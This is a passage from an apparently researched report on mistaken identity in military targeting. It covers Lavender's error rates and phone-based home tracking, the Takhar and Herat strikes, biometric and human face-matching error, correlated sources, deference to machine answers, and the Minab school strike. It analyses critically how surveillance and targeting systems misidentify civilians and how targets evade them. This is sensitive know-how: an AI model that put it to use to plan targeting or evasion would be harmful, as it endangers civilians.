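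War makes these last two signs much less informative, because civilians flee their homes and replace lost phones. One of the officers said Palestinians changed phones all the time during the war. A model trained on peacetime data could mistake a displaced family's behaviour for a militant's.

Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender probably uses positive-unlabelled learning, in which developers label only the supposed members of an armed group and leave everyone else unlabelled, because nobody has checked whether they are civilians. Any mistake in the labels spreads to people who resemble the mislabelled ones. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training examples of Hamas operatives included civil defence workers, which made the system more likely to pick out civilians. An adversary who falsified the labels would cause the same kind of error, but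 in this account the army caused it itself.

Lavender also flagged relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people whose phone had once belonged to a militant. In the last two cases, the system had attached a militant's record to another man, so even an accurate score for the militant would have made the other man a target.

### From a few dozen targets to 37,000

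In earlier wars, Israel reserved attacks on named people in their homes for a few dozen senior commanders, and officers investigated each one individually. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army allowed such attacks on any member of Hamas's military wing. It hadn't routinely tracked junior members, so it relied on Lavender to find them. About two weeks into the war, it let officers adopt the system's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

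At its peak, the list contained about 37,000 people. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said the number changed constantly because it depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. On days without enough targets, he said, officers attacked people with lower scores. Another source said the list included some minors.

B. said he spent about 20 seconds checking each target. He listened to a voice to make sure that the target was a man, since the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women. This check would catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his son, his brother or a male stranger. B. told Abraham that phones passed to other men caused most of Lavender's mistakes, and that the army often bombed the new user at home with his family.

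### What the 10 percent error means

Before the army approved the lists, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They concluded that it was right about 90 percent of them, so the 10 percent error seems to be the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged. If the same rate held for all 37,000 people flagged, about 3,700 were flagged by mistake.

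A false match rate or false positive rate would measure how often the system flags people who aren't militants. If 10 percent of Gaza's civilians had been flagged, the list would have contained more than 200,000 names. The 3,700 people wrongly flagged are about 0.16 percent of the population, so the army could have reported that figure as the false positive rate for the same performance. At a similar rate, SKYNET's results would have been almost entirely false alarms, because couriers were much rarer among Pakistan's phone users than militants were in Gaza.

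The army has not published the check, so outsiders cannot tell how reliable the figure is. If the sample contained 300 people, the sampling error would be about 3 percentage points either way. A bigger problem is that the staff may have judged each person using the same phone records that Lavender used. If a record linked a number to the wrong man, the staff could have repeated the error.

It is also unclear what counted as correct. The investigation describes the 90 percent as accuracy in identifying affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere presents the other 10 percent as people who did not belong to its military wing. A clerk in a Hamas-run ministry might be affiliated with Hamas without being a fighter. The 90 percent figure also applied to the threshold in use at the time. When officers later lowered the threshold, they probably added people whom Lavender misidentified more often, so 3,700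 may be too low for the list at its peak.

The sample apparently tested whether the people on the list belonged to Hamas, not whether they were carrying their phones when the army attacked. If some were not, the chance of hitting the right person would be lower than 90 percent. For example, if 90 percent of those on the list were militants and the army had the right man's phone 90 percent of the time, only 81 percent of the attacks would have been aimed at a militant from the list, before allowing for anyone who had left the building.

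### "Where's Daddy?"

After Lavender produced a name, other programs tracked the person's phone. One, "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when the person entered the family home, and the officer then marked the house for bombing. Human Rights Watch confirmed that Israel used a tool with this function but did not confirm any other technical details. It could not document when or where Israel used these tools, or what other information officers combined with them.

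The army first entered several thousand people into the tracking programs, including Hamas's elite forces and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. It later added everyone Lavender had marked, according to one of Abraham's sources. One officer said he once added about 1,200 targets on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

Hours sometimes passed between the alert and the attack. In one case, the army learned that its target was at home at eight in the evening, and the air force bombed the house at three in the morning. By then he had moved to another house with his family, but two other families with children were in the bombed building. Three sources said they had witnessed an attack in which the target was not at home. One said officers sometimes checked the target's location again and sometimes assumed he was still where he had been a few hours earlier.

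This kind of error can occur without a borrowed phone or false data. The alert may have been correct when the officer received it, but the army treated it as still correct seven hours later. A militant could benefit from the delay by leaving, whether or not he knew about the alert.

The harm to people other than the target depended on the weapons the army chose and the number of civilian deaths it allowed. It preferred unguided bombs for junior targets, and these could bring down a whole house. Two sources said it allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target. It authorised more than 100 for some senior commanders. According to UN figures, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month came from 1,340 families. This fits the officers' description of attacks on homes, but it doesn't show how many attacks began with an alert from a phone.

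Imprecise locations also made some attacks larger. B. said the army once brought down four buildings when it knew only that the target was in one of them. On 17 October 2023, Israel killed its intended target, Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander, in the Al-Bureij refugee camp. According to Abraham, the army had only an imprecise location for him and authorised the killing of about 300 civilians. A resident said the attack destroyed 16 to 18 houses.

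Israel also used phones to estimate how many civilians were nearby. Human Rights Watch describes a system that tracked over a million phones and divided Gaza into 620 areas, coloured by how many residents had left. Abraham's sources described software that started with the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share who had apparently fled the neighbourhood. If half had left, the software counted five people in a house where ten had lived. But displaced relatives might have moved in, and a family whose phones had run out of power could seem to have left. One source said the army bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding there.

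For junior targets, the army also dropped its usual post-attack check, which had included listening to relatives' phone calls to find out who had died. Without it, officers often didn't know whether they had killed the man they were after, so they couldn't measure how often a phone had led them to the wrong person.

Abraham reported that by April 2024 the army had stopped producing large numbers of junior targets for attacks on homes, partly because of American pressure. By then, most houses in Gaza were damaged or destroyed and most residents were displaced, so records of where people lived had also become much less useful.

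### The Israeli military's denial

In a statement published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026, Israel's military (IDF, 2024) calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references existing intelligence. It says the database is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack, and that being in it is not enough to make someone a target. According to the IDF, an analyst has to identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer has to approve it, and a commander decides whether to strike. In a separate reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", and denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

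This last denial about AI is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200. Human Rights Watch reports that he described a machine-learning tool for finding "new terrorists", which Israel had first used in Gaza in 2021. The organization believes the tool was either Lavender or something based on the same technology. According to Transcend, the officer also said that his unit ranked people and set a threshold, but he insisted that humans made the decisions.

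The lecture is good evidence that Israel had software that scored people, but it can't show how officers used the scores after 7 October. Accounts of that use differ partly because the IDF describes what its procedures require, while Abraham's sources describe what they did. An officer who listened to a voice for 20 seconds may have met the requirement for an analyst's review. Records of individual strikes could help settle the dispute, but the army has not released them.

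### Matching and faking voices

A voice could help an army check who is holding a phone. Speaker recognition software compares voice templates, much as face recognition software compares face templates. B.'s check was far simpler, since it only distinguished men from women.

+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reports that Unit 8200 stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' calls on Microsoft's servers and that the army used information from them to plan airstrikes. The recordings could provide samples for voice matching, but calls can be stored and listened to without software that recognises the speakers. The report is therefore not evidence that Israel chose targets by matching voices.

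Voice matching would also make mistakes, particularly on a bad line, as RAND's test with degraded recordings suggests. A cloned voice, a software-generated imitation of the commander's, might in principle persuade an analyst that he still had his phone when someone else was using it. There seems to be no public report of a cloned voice misdirecting a strike. A voice check also works only when somebody speaks, so it could not reveal that a child was carrying a silent phone that an army was tracking.

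## What happens to the target and to the person mistaken for them

False identity data can have four outcomes. The army may lose sight of the target, his identity may be assigned to someone else, his record may merge with another person's, or someone may frame a person who isn't wanted. The table shows each outcome for the hunted militia commander.

| Outcome | Who gains | Who is in danger | What the record shows afterwards |
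|---|---|---|---|
| Disappearance: the commander covers his face and switches off his phone | The commander | People the army flags by mistake while it keeps looking | An old entry with no new sightings |
| Transfer: the commander's son uses his phone | The commander, even if he didn't plan it | The son and anyone near him | Sightings of the commander in places he hasn't been |
| Merger: analysts decide that a shopkeeper's name is the commander's alias | The commander, if the army kills the shopkeeper and stops looking | The shopkeeper and anyone near him | One man with two names |
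| Framing: an informant says his rival commands a militia | The informant | The rival and his household | A new enemy, whom every later match seems to confirm |

After a transfer, the record may still describe the commander correctly while the army follows his son. A merger mixes facts about two people in one file, such as the commander's rank and the shopkeeper's address. Transfers and mergers can happen by accident, but framing requires someone to lie. An operator who sees a strong match may not be able to tell which of these has happened, or whether anything is wrong.

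### How hiding makes the remaining alerts less reliable

Suppose the commander passes a checkpoint among 10,000 other people. The system flags him 95 percent of the time and raises one false alert per 10,000 people. On average, each crowd produces 0.95 correct alerts and one false one, so about 49 percent of alerts are correct. The table shows what happens if he evades the system and cuts its detection rate to 10 percent, if five uninvolved people carry identifiers linked to him and each triggers an alert half the time, or if both happen.

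| Situation | Correct alerts per crowd | False alerts per crowd | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 0.95 | 1 | 49% |
| The commander dodges | 0.10 | 1 | 9% |
| Five others carry his identifiers | 0.95 | 3.5 | 21% |
| Both | 0.10 | 3.5 | 3% |

Dodging doesn't add false alerts, but it removes most of the correct ones, so a larger share of the remaining alerts are false. If soldiers still trust alerts as much as before, each one is more dangerous to bystanders, even though the commander has done nothing to them.

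The total danger also grows if the army keeps looking until it finds him. At a 95 percent detection rate, it can expect about one false alert by the time it catches him. At 10 percent, it has to search ten such crowds on average and can expect ten false alerts. If the five others also carry his identifiers, it can expect 35 false alerts, although soldiers who question people instead of shooting them could soon rule those five out.

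The army may not notice that anything has changed. When the commander dodges, alerts fall from about two per crowd to about one, a drop that could easily be due to chance. When he also spreads his identifiers, alerts rise to 3.6, and the system may appear to be finding him more often.

### The Takhar strike

On 2 September 2010, US special forces attacked a car in Takhar, a province in northern Afghanistan. Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research organisation, wrote the best-documented account of the strike and concluded that the attackers had merged the identities of two men.

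The NATO-led force in Afghanistan, ISAF, announced the strike the same day. ISAF Joint Command's *Coalition forces conduct precision strike against senior IMU member in Takhar province* (2010) describes the target as a senior member of the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan (IMU), a militant group. ISAF also believed he was Takhar's deputy shadow governor, an official in the Taliban's parallel administration. It reported eight to twelve insurgents killed or injured and said several passengers had carried weapons. The aircraft hit only one car in a convoy of six.

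Allegations that the dead were civilians came immediately. Ten days later, ISAF Joint Command's *Assessment of civilian casualties in Takhar complete* (2010) named the target as Muhammad Amin and said ISAF was very confident that he had been in the car and died. A joint team of ISAF and Afghan government officials could not rule out civilian casualties, but saw no campaign material on the outside of the car in the aircraft's video.

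In *The Takhar attack*, Clark (2011) identifies the dead man as Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001. He was campaigning for his nephew, a parliamentary candidate, and the nine men who died with him were also campaigners. Clark interviewed survivors, witnesses, police, Afghan officials and senior officers of the unit that carried out the attack.

According to extracts in emptywheel's *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence*, those officers told her how the hunt had started. Information from a detainee in American custody led the unit to one of his relatives, Amin, and analysts mapped the phones in Amin's network. They came to believe that someone had passed Amin the SIM card for a number he had been calling in Kabul, and that he had started calling himself Zabet Amanullah. Zabet Amanullah was another man's real name, and they were following that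 man's phone.

When Clark pressed the officers about the real Amanullah, they replied that they were "targeting the telephones", not tracking a name. They may well have followed the right phone from Kabul to Takhar without a break, but this doesn't answer her objection, because it couldn't establish that the phone's user was a Taliban official.

The defence given by General David Petraeus, then ISAF's commander, has the same problem. In a January 2011 interview published for the American broadcaster PBS (Bailey 2011, *General David Petraeus*), he said of the identification that "we didn't think; in this case, with respect, we knew". He cited days of continuous surveillance and very precise intelligence about what the man had been doing in Kabul and Takhar. But Amanullah lived in Kabul and had travelled to Takhar, so accurate surveillance of him would have produced much the same reports. Petraeus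 also called the dead man the head of the IMU in Afghanistan, a higher rank than ISAF had originally given him.

In March 2011, two months after the interview, the researcher Michael Semple met Amin alive in Pakistan. Daily Kos' *A Targeted Killing* quotes Semple as writing that the man carried an identity card, had been deputy governor of Takhar and described family relationships that the special forces had in their notes. Semple had once worked with Amanullah, so he wasn't neutral. But Clark's organisation told ISAF, in a reply quoted in *Pretty Unreal* (Foust, 2011), that she had checked Amin's biography against information from the special forces and from two independent sources. ISAF still insisted that the two men were one person.

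Clark's account is much better supported than ISAF's. Petraeus said ISAF had shown its evidence to some groups in confidence, but outsiders can't assess it. ISAF's claim that Amin died in the car is also very hard to reconcile with his survival.

No public evidence shows that anyone deliberately deceived the Americans. Many Afghans suspected that a powerful local rival of Amanullah's had passed on a false tip. The rival denied it, and the US military told Clark that it had received no such tip, had tracked the phones for months and had never heard of the man. He won a seat in parliament two weeks after the attack, and a provincial official said the attack had left him stronger. He benefited, but that does not show that he caused the mistake. The extracts describe an accidental merger that began with the analysts' inference about a SIM card.

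### A false informant in Herat

An Afghan court did find deliberate deception behind another American attack. On 22 August 2008, air strikes intended for Taliban insurgents destroyed several houses in Herat province. The news report *Afghan sentenced to death over killer US air strikes* says Afghan government and United Nations investigations found that around 90 civilians had died, many of them children. The US military counted 33 civilians and 22 militants dead.

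The court sentenced Mohammad Nader to death for giving false information that led to the strikes. According to StrategyPage (2009), he had apparently told American intelligence officers the location of a house where some of his enemies lived.

This was a conviction by a court of first instance, and the reports don't describe the evidence, explain how the Americans had checked the tip, or mention biometrics. The case is good evidence that an informant can use a foreign army against his rivals, but it doesn't show how often this happens or whether a recognition system would have made it easier.

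More often, the public record doesn't distinguish lies from mistakes. Human Rights Watch's *The US Must Address the National Guard Shooting Suspect's CIA Training* (2026) reports that the Zero Units, Afghan strike forces that the CIA trained and oversaw, often targeted civilians because of mistaken identity or poor intelligence. The poor intelligence could have come from a neighbour's malicious tip, an honest mistake or an old address.

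### How errors survive a strike

If the army kills the wrong man and doesn't realise it, its files will wrongly list a civilian as a dead enemy and a living enemy as dead.

Both errors spread after the Takhar strike. Later that month, Long War Journal's *‘Taliban military commissioner’ captured in Afghan north* (2010) reported that special forces had captured the commander who replaced Amin, although Amin was still alive. It mentioned the controversy over the strike but, citing ISAF, described the other people killed, who were campaigners, as eight to 12 of Amin's bodyguards.

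A public statement can misidentify the dead even when internal records are correct. *Kill or Capture 3* (Clark, 2011) describes an air strike in Paktika province in October 2007, after which the coalition announced that it had killed several militants. A classified damage assessment, later published by WikiLeaks, listed six dead, none of them Taliban. One was the owner of the house, whose hands were bound and who was probably the insurgents' prisoner. His family had only the public statement, which wouldn't have misled an analyst with access to the assessment.

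Relatives have sometimes corrected such an account by showing people the bodies. Amnesty International (2016) reports that an American plane killed seven women and girls who were collecting firewood in Laghman province in September 2012. When their families heard that international forces claimed to have killed only insurgents, they carried the bodies to the town of Mihtarlam to show that the dead were women. This is much harder for the family of an adult man, because his body does not show whether he was a fighter or a campaign worker. Clark notes that ISAF usually apologized quickly for the deaths of women and children.

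Men reported dead have often turned up alive. *You Never Die Twice* (2014), by Reprieve, a legal charity that campaigns against drone strikes, found that the targeted men in its study were reported killed more than three times on average before they actually died. It counted as many as 1,147 people who may have died in attempts to kill 41 men in Pakistan and Yemen, about 28 for each man. The 1,147 include bystanders and possibly other militants, so the figure doesn't measure mistaken identity. Many of the false reports of death came from the press and may never have entered an American database. Airwars, for example, lists Fahd al-Quso of al-Qaeda among those supposedly killed in Pakistan in September 2010, but he emerged alive that December.

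A false report of a target's death can help him, because the army may stop looking for him. *Did a Top Taliban Leader Fake His Own Death* (Harper's, 2013) discusses Ahmadullah, the Taliban's intelligence chief, who supposedly died in 2001. His brother denied that there had ever been a funeral. The reporter Mujib Mashal investigated but could not establish whether Ahmadullah had faked his death or "merely got lucky". If a target recorded as dead reappears, an operator may dismiss a correct match as a software error.

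A false record could also lead software to repeat the mistake. If analysts used the Takhar file as a training example, the software could treat Amanullah's campaign calls and his journey from Kabul as signs of a Taliban leader. People who had phoned him might also get higher scores for contact with a known enemy. No public source shows that anyone used the file this way, but Lavender was reportedly trained on data about civil defence workers labelled as Hamas operatives, which makes the risk plausible.

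Ordinary testing might not reveal that people have been wrongly labelled. Suppose a test file labels 1,000 people as militants, 100 of them wrongly. Software that correctly rejected those 100 and recognised everyone else would score 90 percent, while software that matched every label, including the 100 wrong ones, would score 100 percent, so a developer who trusted the labels would choose the worse program.

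### Who is most exposed

People who share a phone risk being mistaken for its owner, and the sharing itself may look suspicious. According to an article by the spy museum SPYSCAPE, SKYNET's analysis considered whether handsets passed from person to person. The article is a weak source, but checking for shared handsets would make sense as a way to find couriers. It would also flag relatives who can't afford a phone each.

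Contact with wanted people is another risk. Amanullah came to the analysts' attention because Amin called him, and he could easily have had innocent reasons to know a Taliban official from his own province. Former fighters, relatives, local politicians and reporters often have such contacts. The nine campaigners were at risk only because they travelled with Amanullah. According to an extract from Clark's executive summary, ISAF's statements and her discussions with senior officers suggested that the military inferred that people were combatants from their closeness to a target.

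Men of fighting age are also at greater risk because some checks treat their sex as evidence against them. Clark cites a report by the journalist Jean MacKenzie about an air strike on a market and picnic in Helmand in 2007. A spokesman for British forces reportedly said the gathering must have been Taliban because no women were present.

Anna Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, argues in the Lieber Institute's *The Body Does Not Lie, or Does It* that designers build biometric systems around a "normal" body, so the systems can fail people with disabilities. A prosthetic limb, a facial difference or a visual impairment can prevent a system from registering someone, or produce a match with low confidence. Greipl warns that soldiers may treat an ambiguous reading as a sign of danger, for example when they scan a civilian with autism. Someone the system can't register may also miss out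 on aid or early warnings.

Greipl doesn't measure how often any of this happens in war. A low match score differs from a false match, and may even make a person harder to mistake for someone on a watchlist. The danger is greatest if soldiers treat a failed scan as evasion, since a facial injury and a deliberate disguise can both produce a poor match. Facial injuries are common in war, so this could affect many civilians.

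Greipl recommends testing systems with disabled people and letting the software use another trait, such as voice or gait, when one is unreliable. She also suggests thresholds that adapt to the person. These would need care, because lowering someone's threshold would also expose that person to more false matches.

### Bilal Abdul Kareem's lawsuit

A person who suspects he is on a targeting list by mistake has to confirm this before he can correct the record. Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who interviewed rebel fighters in Syria, tried to do so in court. He said he had narrowly escaped five air strikes between June and August 2016. According to the complaint, a Hellfire missile fired by a drone destroyed his staff's vehicle, and the blast overturned the one he was sitting in.

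Kareem and Ahmad Zaidan sued the CIA, the Defense Department and other agencies in 2017. Kareem asked the court to declare his listing unlawful, order his removal from the list, and give him a chance to contest any future listing. In 2018, a district court dismissed Zaidan's claims but allowed Kareem's constitutional claims to continue, including his claim that the government owed him notice and a hearing. The government then argued that the case would expose state secrets. In *Kareem v. Haspel*, decided in September 2019, the court acknowledged that there may be no right more essential than due process before the government takes a life, but held that it had to dismiss the case.

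Techdirt called this reasoning circular, since Kareem needed the secret information to show that the government had violated his rights. The state secrets ruling didn't stand, but in *Kareem v. Haspel* (2021) the D.C. Circuit appeals court held that he lacked standing, the legal right to bring a case, because he hadn't plausibly shown that the strikes were American or aimed at him. Many armed groups and several foreign states were fighting in Syria, and the strikes took place around Idlib and Aleppo, two major battlefields. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case and gave no reason, according to Reprieve's *US Supreme Court rejects journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem’s ‘kill list’ lawsuit*.

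The appeals court's view of the evidence was reasonable, because a reporter working on those battlefields could have been near five strikes without being the target of any. No court decided whether Kareem was on a list, so the case doesn't show that a targeting system misidentified him. But a man who was on the list by mistake might have had no better evidence than Kareem, because the government would have held the proof, and he would have needed some of it to get a hearing.

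The family of Zabet Amanullah knew about the strike and who had carried it out, but they did no better. His son-in-law, Habib Rahman, a bank worker who lost five relatives, went to court in London. He challenged a British police agency's alleged role in compiling the military's list of people to kill or capture, according to Clark's 2013 article on the lawsuit. The agency denied this role, and a judge refused to let the case proceed to judicial review, according to the Afghanistan Analysts Network. Even if Rahman had won, the ruling would have concerned the agency's part in the list, and ISAF could have gone on recording his father-in-law as Muhammad Amin.

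## When a second source or a human check catches the error

An analyst can sometimes find a false record before a strike by consulting a second source or asking a colleague to check the match, whereas a family may spend years failing to correct it afterward. How much the check helps depends on whether the second source or colleague could have reached a different answer.

### How much a second source adds

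A second source corroborates a claim only to the extent that it could have disagreed with the first. If one newspaper prints a rumour and another copies it, someone who reads both has no more reason to believe it than someone who reads one.

The effect can be written in odds:

odds after = odds before × *L*₁ × *L*₂

*L*₁ is how many times more likely the first source is to report a match if the man is the commander than if he isn't. *L*₂ is the same ratio for the second source, given that the first has already reported a match.

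Suppose the odds that a man in the street is the commander start at 1 to 1,000. Two sources each report a match, which is 100 times as likely if he is the commander as if he is not. If the sources are independent, the odds become 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91 percent. If the second source repeats the first, it would have reported a match whoever the man was, so its likelihood ratio, *L*₂, is 1. The odds are then 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9 percent, although the operator still sees two matches.

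Many pairs of sources are partly independent. Assume both sources always recognise the real commander, and each mistakes a stranger for him 1 percent of the time. The table shows what happens if the second source sometimes copies the first.

| How often the second source copies the first | Probability that the man is the commander after two matches |
|---|---|
| Never | 91% |
| 1% of the time | 83% |
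| 10% of the time | 48% |
| 50% of the time | 17% |
| Always | 9% |

Even occasional copying between sources makes the second source much less useful as a check, because two accurate sources rarely make the same mistake independently. Copying soon becomes the main reason both are wrong, and testing each source separately won't reveal this. An adversary also has good reason to look for whatever the two sources share, since falsifying it can corrupt both.

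### One lie behind several sources

The tractor dealer whose competitor accused him of commanding a militia could easily appear to have four sources against him.

| What the analyst sees | Where it comes from | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| A strong face match | The photograph in his file | The man on camera is the tractor dealer |
| His phone in the same street | The number in his file | The tractor dealer's phone is there |
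| A match in an ally's database | A copy of his file | The ally received the file |
| A high risk score | Calls to cousins whom the army suspects because they know him | He talks to his cousins |

The face match and the phone are fairly independent of each other, and together they are good evidence of where the tractor dealer is, but neither could have contradicted the competitor's story. An officer could have checked that story by asking a neighbour what the man does for a living, without mentioning the accusation. The dealer's sales records could also have contradicted it, as could surveillance showing him at work while the militia commander was somewhere else.

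In Takhar, likewise, more surveillance of the phone couldn't have shown that its user and Muhammad Amin were different men, but finding Amin could.

To discover that several reports have one origin, an analyst has to trace each back to whoever made the original observation. This can be difficult because agencies often hide their sources from each other to protect informants.

Requiring two independent sources to agree, like requiring two recognition models to agree, protects strangers from being misidentified but makes it easier for a target to hide. If each source finds a targeted commander 95 percent of the time, both find him only about 90 percent of the time.

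### How well people match unfamiliar faces

The second source is often a person who compares the two pictures. Most people are not good at comparing strangers' faces, though they may expect to be because they easily recognise friends and relatives in poor photographs.

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested 30 officers at the Sydney passport office. Each officer had ten seconds to decide whether a photograph showed the volunteer standing at the desk. The officers accepted 14 percent of the false photographs and rejected 6 percent of the valid ones. The test was easy in some ways, because the photographs were only days old and the researchers picked each false one from a small, varied group of students. A real impostor could look for someone who resembles him much more closely.

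When the researchers later tested officers and students on pairs of photographs, the officers took longer but were about as accurate. Years in the job made no measurable difference in any of the tests. Ability varied widely between individuals. Some got everything right, while others scored below 70 percent on a test where guessing would give 50. White and colleagues point out that passport officers rarely find out whether their decisions were correct, so they have little chance to learn from mistakes. Soldiers who review targets may get even less feedback if nobody investigates who died.

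Matching faces by eye becomes harder when software has already picked out the most similar ones. In White, Dunn and colleagues' *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), a program searched more than a million Australian passport pictures and showed participants the eight closest to an applicant's photograph. Participants had to pick out the applicant or answer "not there". Students were right for 45 percent of adult applicants and 39 percent of child applicants. The applicant was present in half of the lists, so someone who always answered "not there" would have been right 50 percent of the time.

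Passport officers who used the software in their daily work did no better than untrained people. A group of specialist examiners was about 20 percentage points more accurate, though they probably still made many mistakes. There were only seven of them, and the test can't separate the effect of training from that of selecting talented people.

The pictures of adults were almost ten years apart on average. An army may have a more recent photograph, but its second picture may come from a drone. The experiment resembles an analyst's review of a watchlist search more closely than the passport-desk test does, because the software also gives the analyst lookalikes.

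A weak check can still be useful. In the city with ten wanted people among 100,000, NEC's software would find all ten and also flag about 100 others. A reviewer who performed as well as the officers at their desks would accept about nine of the ten and 14 of the 100, raising precision from 9 to 40 percent. But the software flagged those 100 because it found them similar to somebody on the list. If that similarity led the reviewer to accept half of them, precision would rise only to about 16 percent.

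### The 97.53 percent argument

Legal scholars writing in 2025 about face recognition in targeting asked when human confirmation would become unnecessary. They imagined a drone that checks the face of a person an army has decided to kill. In one version, the commander of a unit on the ground gives the order after the match. In the other, the drone attacks by itself. The scholars saw no legal difference between the two if the commander gives the order immediately, without further confirmation. Such an approval also does nothing to catch a false match.

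They favour keeping a person in the process for now, because face recognition is unreliable in poor conditions. But they put human accuracy at 97.53 percent and argue that once software does better than people even in those conditions, there will be no logical reason to prefer human confirmation. They reply to the objection that a person is a valuable safeguard by arguing that soldiers make more mistakes when they are confused, tired or afraid in combat, whereas software doesn't tire or feel fear.

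The figure of 97.53 percent matches a result that Neeraj Kumar and colleagues published in 2009, which face recognition researchers have often used as a human benchmark. They showed online workers pairs of news photographs, mostly of public figures, and asked whether both showed the same person. Half of the pairs did. The average of ten workers' answers for each pair was correct for 97.53 percent of pairs when the pictures were cropped to the face, 99.20 percent when the whole picture was visible, and 94.27 percent when only the face was covered. The workers could therefore often judge from things like hair and background.

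This is a very different task from the ones in the passport experiments.

| Task | Who did it | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two cropped news photographs | Online workers, ten answers averaged | 97.53% |
| Compare a person with a photograph taken days earlier | Passport officers | 90% |
| Compare two photographs taken minutes apart with different cameras | Passport officers | 79% |
| Find an adult applicant among eight lookalikes, or say he is absent | Students | 45% |

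People's accuracy at matching faces depends on the task. The 97.53 percent figure in the argument comes from workers who compared pairs of pictures and probably knew some of the faces, and it combines several people's answers. One analyst looking at a stranger in drone footage would almost certainly do worse. This supports the scholars' case against relying on human confirmation, but it also means that software beating 97.53 percent on one test is weak evidence about whether software or a human analyst is better in the field.

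Software with that accuracy would also be unsafe to use in a search. Suppose it wrongly matched different people in 2.47 percent of comparisons. If it compared each passer-by with a watchlist of 100 people, the formula for gallery searches gives a 92 percent chance of a false alert for someone who isn't on the list. The scholars mostly have in mind a drone looking for one known face, which is more favorable to their argument, but the drone would still falsely match about 25 of every 1,000 people it scanned.

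The software's "confirmation rate" for a match shouldn't be compared directly with the human accuracy rate, because a high confidence score doesn't mean that the match is probably right. The American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's software to compare pictures of members of the US Congress with police mugshots. The software wrongly matched 28 of them at a confidence threshold of 80 percent. Amazon replied that it recommended 95 percent for police work. A higher threshold would presumably have removed many of the false matches, but the score still wouldn't have been the probability that a match was right.

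The argument's deeper problem is that a less accurate check can still catch errors. In the city, the reviewer is much worse than the software at comparing faces, but he removes most of its false matches in the more favourable calculation. He helps because some of his mistakes differ from the software's. An army should therefore ask whether the reviewer catches enough false matches to justify the delay and the correct matches he rejects.

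The difference between human and software mistakes matters more when an adversary is trying to cause them. A person may question a printed patch on a man's forehead that is meant to fool the software, though a good silicone mask might deceive both. Comparing faces won't expose a false record, whether a person or software does it. The scholars don't address false records, since they assume from the start that the designated person is a lawful target.

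The argument about fatigue is a good one when the only available check is a frightened soldier who has to approach a house under fire. He may be killed, and he may do worse than the camera. But the reviewer can often be an analyst in a quiet room. People also decide what goes into the record and where to set the threshold, so the software still depends on what tired people have entered.

### Deference to the machine's answer

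A human check is less independent when the reviewer already knows the software's answer. In 2020, John Howard and colleagues asked volunteers to judge how similar two faces were. Some saw a label saying that a computer or another person had already judged the pair to be the same or different. The labels didn't make the volunteers any worse at telling faces apart, but they shifted their judgements towards the answer on the label. The effect was the same whether the answer supposedly came from a person or a computer, although the volunteers said they trusted people less.

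This kind of shift is dangerous when the software is wrong. A reviewer who is unsure about a false match becomes more likely to accept it, and the record then contains two judgements that agree. The army could reduce the problem by asking the reviewer to compare the faces before seeing the software's answer.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested whether people would defer to a robot in simulated decisions to kill. In two experiments published in 2024, volunteers briefly saw pictures of enemies and civilians, classified one of the pictures, and then heard a robot's randomly chosen answer. When that answer differed from theirs, the volunteers usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell substantially.

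The volunteers saw the pictures so briefly that taking advice was understandable, and trained crews might behave differently in a real attack. Still, the experiment shows that people can defer heavily to a machine whose advice carries no information, even when deciding whether to kill someone. If a reviewer would have approved almost any match, the approval adds little evidence that the match is correct, much like the source in the first table that always copies.

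### The school in Minab

The American strike on the elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. It is a useful comparison only because a false record passed through several reviews. The case involved a building rather than a biometric match, and no report mentions deception.

The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) draws on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and American records still classified it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images showed separate walls and entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. One analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.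 The military therefore had a second source that correctly contradicted the first, but it apparently never reached the people who chose the target.

Albergotti's sources had blamed analysts for missing these changes. If the later account is correct, at least one analyst saw them, and part of the failure was in passing the information on.

US Central Command prepared the attack with Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 data inputs. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some of the command's staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir said that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Staff who thought the software was checking the intelligence had less reason to check it themselves.

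They also had little time. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, and work on target lists took several minutes instead of hours. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. Officials don't know whether a review would have raised doubts about the target.

According to The New Indian Express, confidence in the site's military classification remained high as intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed it. Each reviewer seems to have started from the same classification, which would mean their agreement didn't independently confirm it. A lawyer who reads that a building is a naval headquarters can assess whether attacking it would be lawful on that basis, but he won't discover from the file that it is a school.

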